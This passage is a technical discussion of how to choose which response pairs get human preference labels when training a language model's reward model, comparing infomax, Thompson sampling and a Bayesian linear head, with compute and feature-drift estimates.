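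One possibility is that the reward model is now used differently. In 2024 it only had to find the best of 100 candidates, and Thompson sampling concentrates labels on the candidates that might be best. In 2026 the language model also learns from the candidates with the lowest estimated rewards, so information about poor responses is directly useful. Training the language model also leaves fewer pairs like E and F for infomax to waste labels on.

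The ensemble may matter too. In 2024 infomax used an ensemble of ten members to choose from 4,950 pairs. In 2026 it used a hundred members to choose from only 120 pairs, so its bias towards pairs with overestimated variance should have been much smaller. The formula published in 2024 may also have made infomax choose pairs by the wrong quantity, as noted earlier.

SEA provides the only direct evidence from a system that trains the language model. Maximum-variance selection produced a better model than double Thompson sampling, and the mixed rule produced a better one still. The experiment covered one summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, and it used the variance of the reward difference instead of the preference probability. Even so, the results make infomax a plausible choice, and they suggest that the Google DeepMind system might gain from choosing one of the two responses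 by a Thompson draw.

### Fitting a Bayesian linear head into the loop

In the Google DeepMind system, the ensemble affects the language model only through the pairs it selects. An experimenter could therefore replace it with a Bayesian linear head and keep the point-estimate head and the policy update unchanged. For each pair, the point-estimate head would give the mean reward difference $m$, and the Bayesian head would give the variance $s^2 = z^\top\Sigma z$. Computing the variance of $\sigma(u)$ for $u\sim\mathcal N(m,s^2)$ then takes one numerical integral per pair, or 120 per prompt.

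Exploration adds little to the computation needed to generate responses. With 4,096 features, scoring 16 candidates for each of 64 prompts and updating the covariance with 64 comparisons takes about 19 billion multiplications. Generating the 2,048 responses that the system needs per batch takes about 3.7 quadrillion multiplications if each response has 200 tokens.

Feature drift is the main difficulty, because the layers beneath the head change with every batch. Recomputing all the old features after each batch would take far more processing than the rest of the run. A frozen copy of the starting model avoids the drift, but it needs 18 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight and has to process every candidate again. A small frozen model like SEA's would need less than a twentieth of that memory and computation, but its features would have to capture what raters care about in mathematics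 and code as well as in summaries.

Alternatively, the head could use the moving features and gradually forget old comparisons. After each batch, the learner would set

$$\Sigma^{-1} \leftarrow \rho\,\Sigma^{-1} + (1-\rho)\lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{64} p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top,$$

where $\rho$ is slightly below 1. With $\rho = 0.99$, the precision matrix holds the equivalent of about 6,400 comparisons. If feature differences have length 1 and spread evenly over 4,096 directions, and $\lambda = 1$, these can never reduce the average variance below 72% of its prior value. The head would then go on choosing pairs mainly by their distance in feature space. Forgetting is practical only if most of the variation lies in far fewer directions, or if the features change slowly enough for $\rho$ to be closer to 1.

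Kakade and co-authors describe a way to approximate the optimistic bonus without storing the matrix. An ensemble of regressors is trained to predict random noise from the features of a policy network. The predictions stay near zero where data are plentiful, because the noise averages out, and vary where data are scarce, because the regressors fit the noise. Gradient steps could keep these regressors up to date as the features change, as they do for the hundred heads. In the linear case, the regressors would also need random starting weights, for the same reason as the ensemble members described earlier.

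Researchers could first compare the candidates for this role on fixed data. *RewardUQ* does this and leaves out language-model training, on the grounds that fine-tuning would confound the quality of the uncertainty estimates with other effects. This is a sensible first filter and needs much less computation. But a head can do well on fixed features and then fail when training changes them, so the final comparison has to run in the online loop, with the random-pair and furthest-apart rules as baselines.
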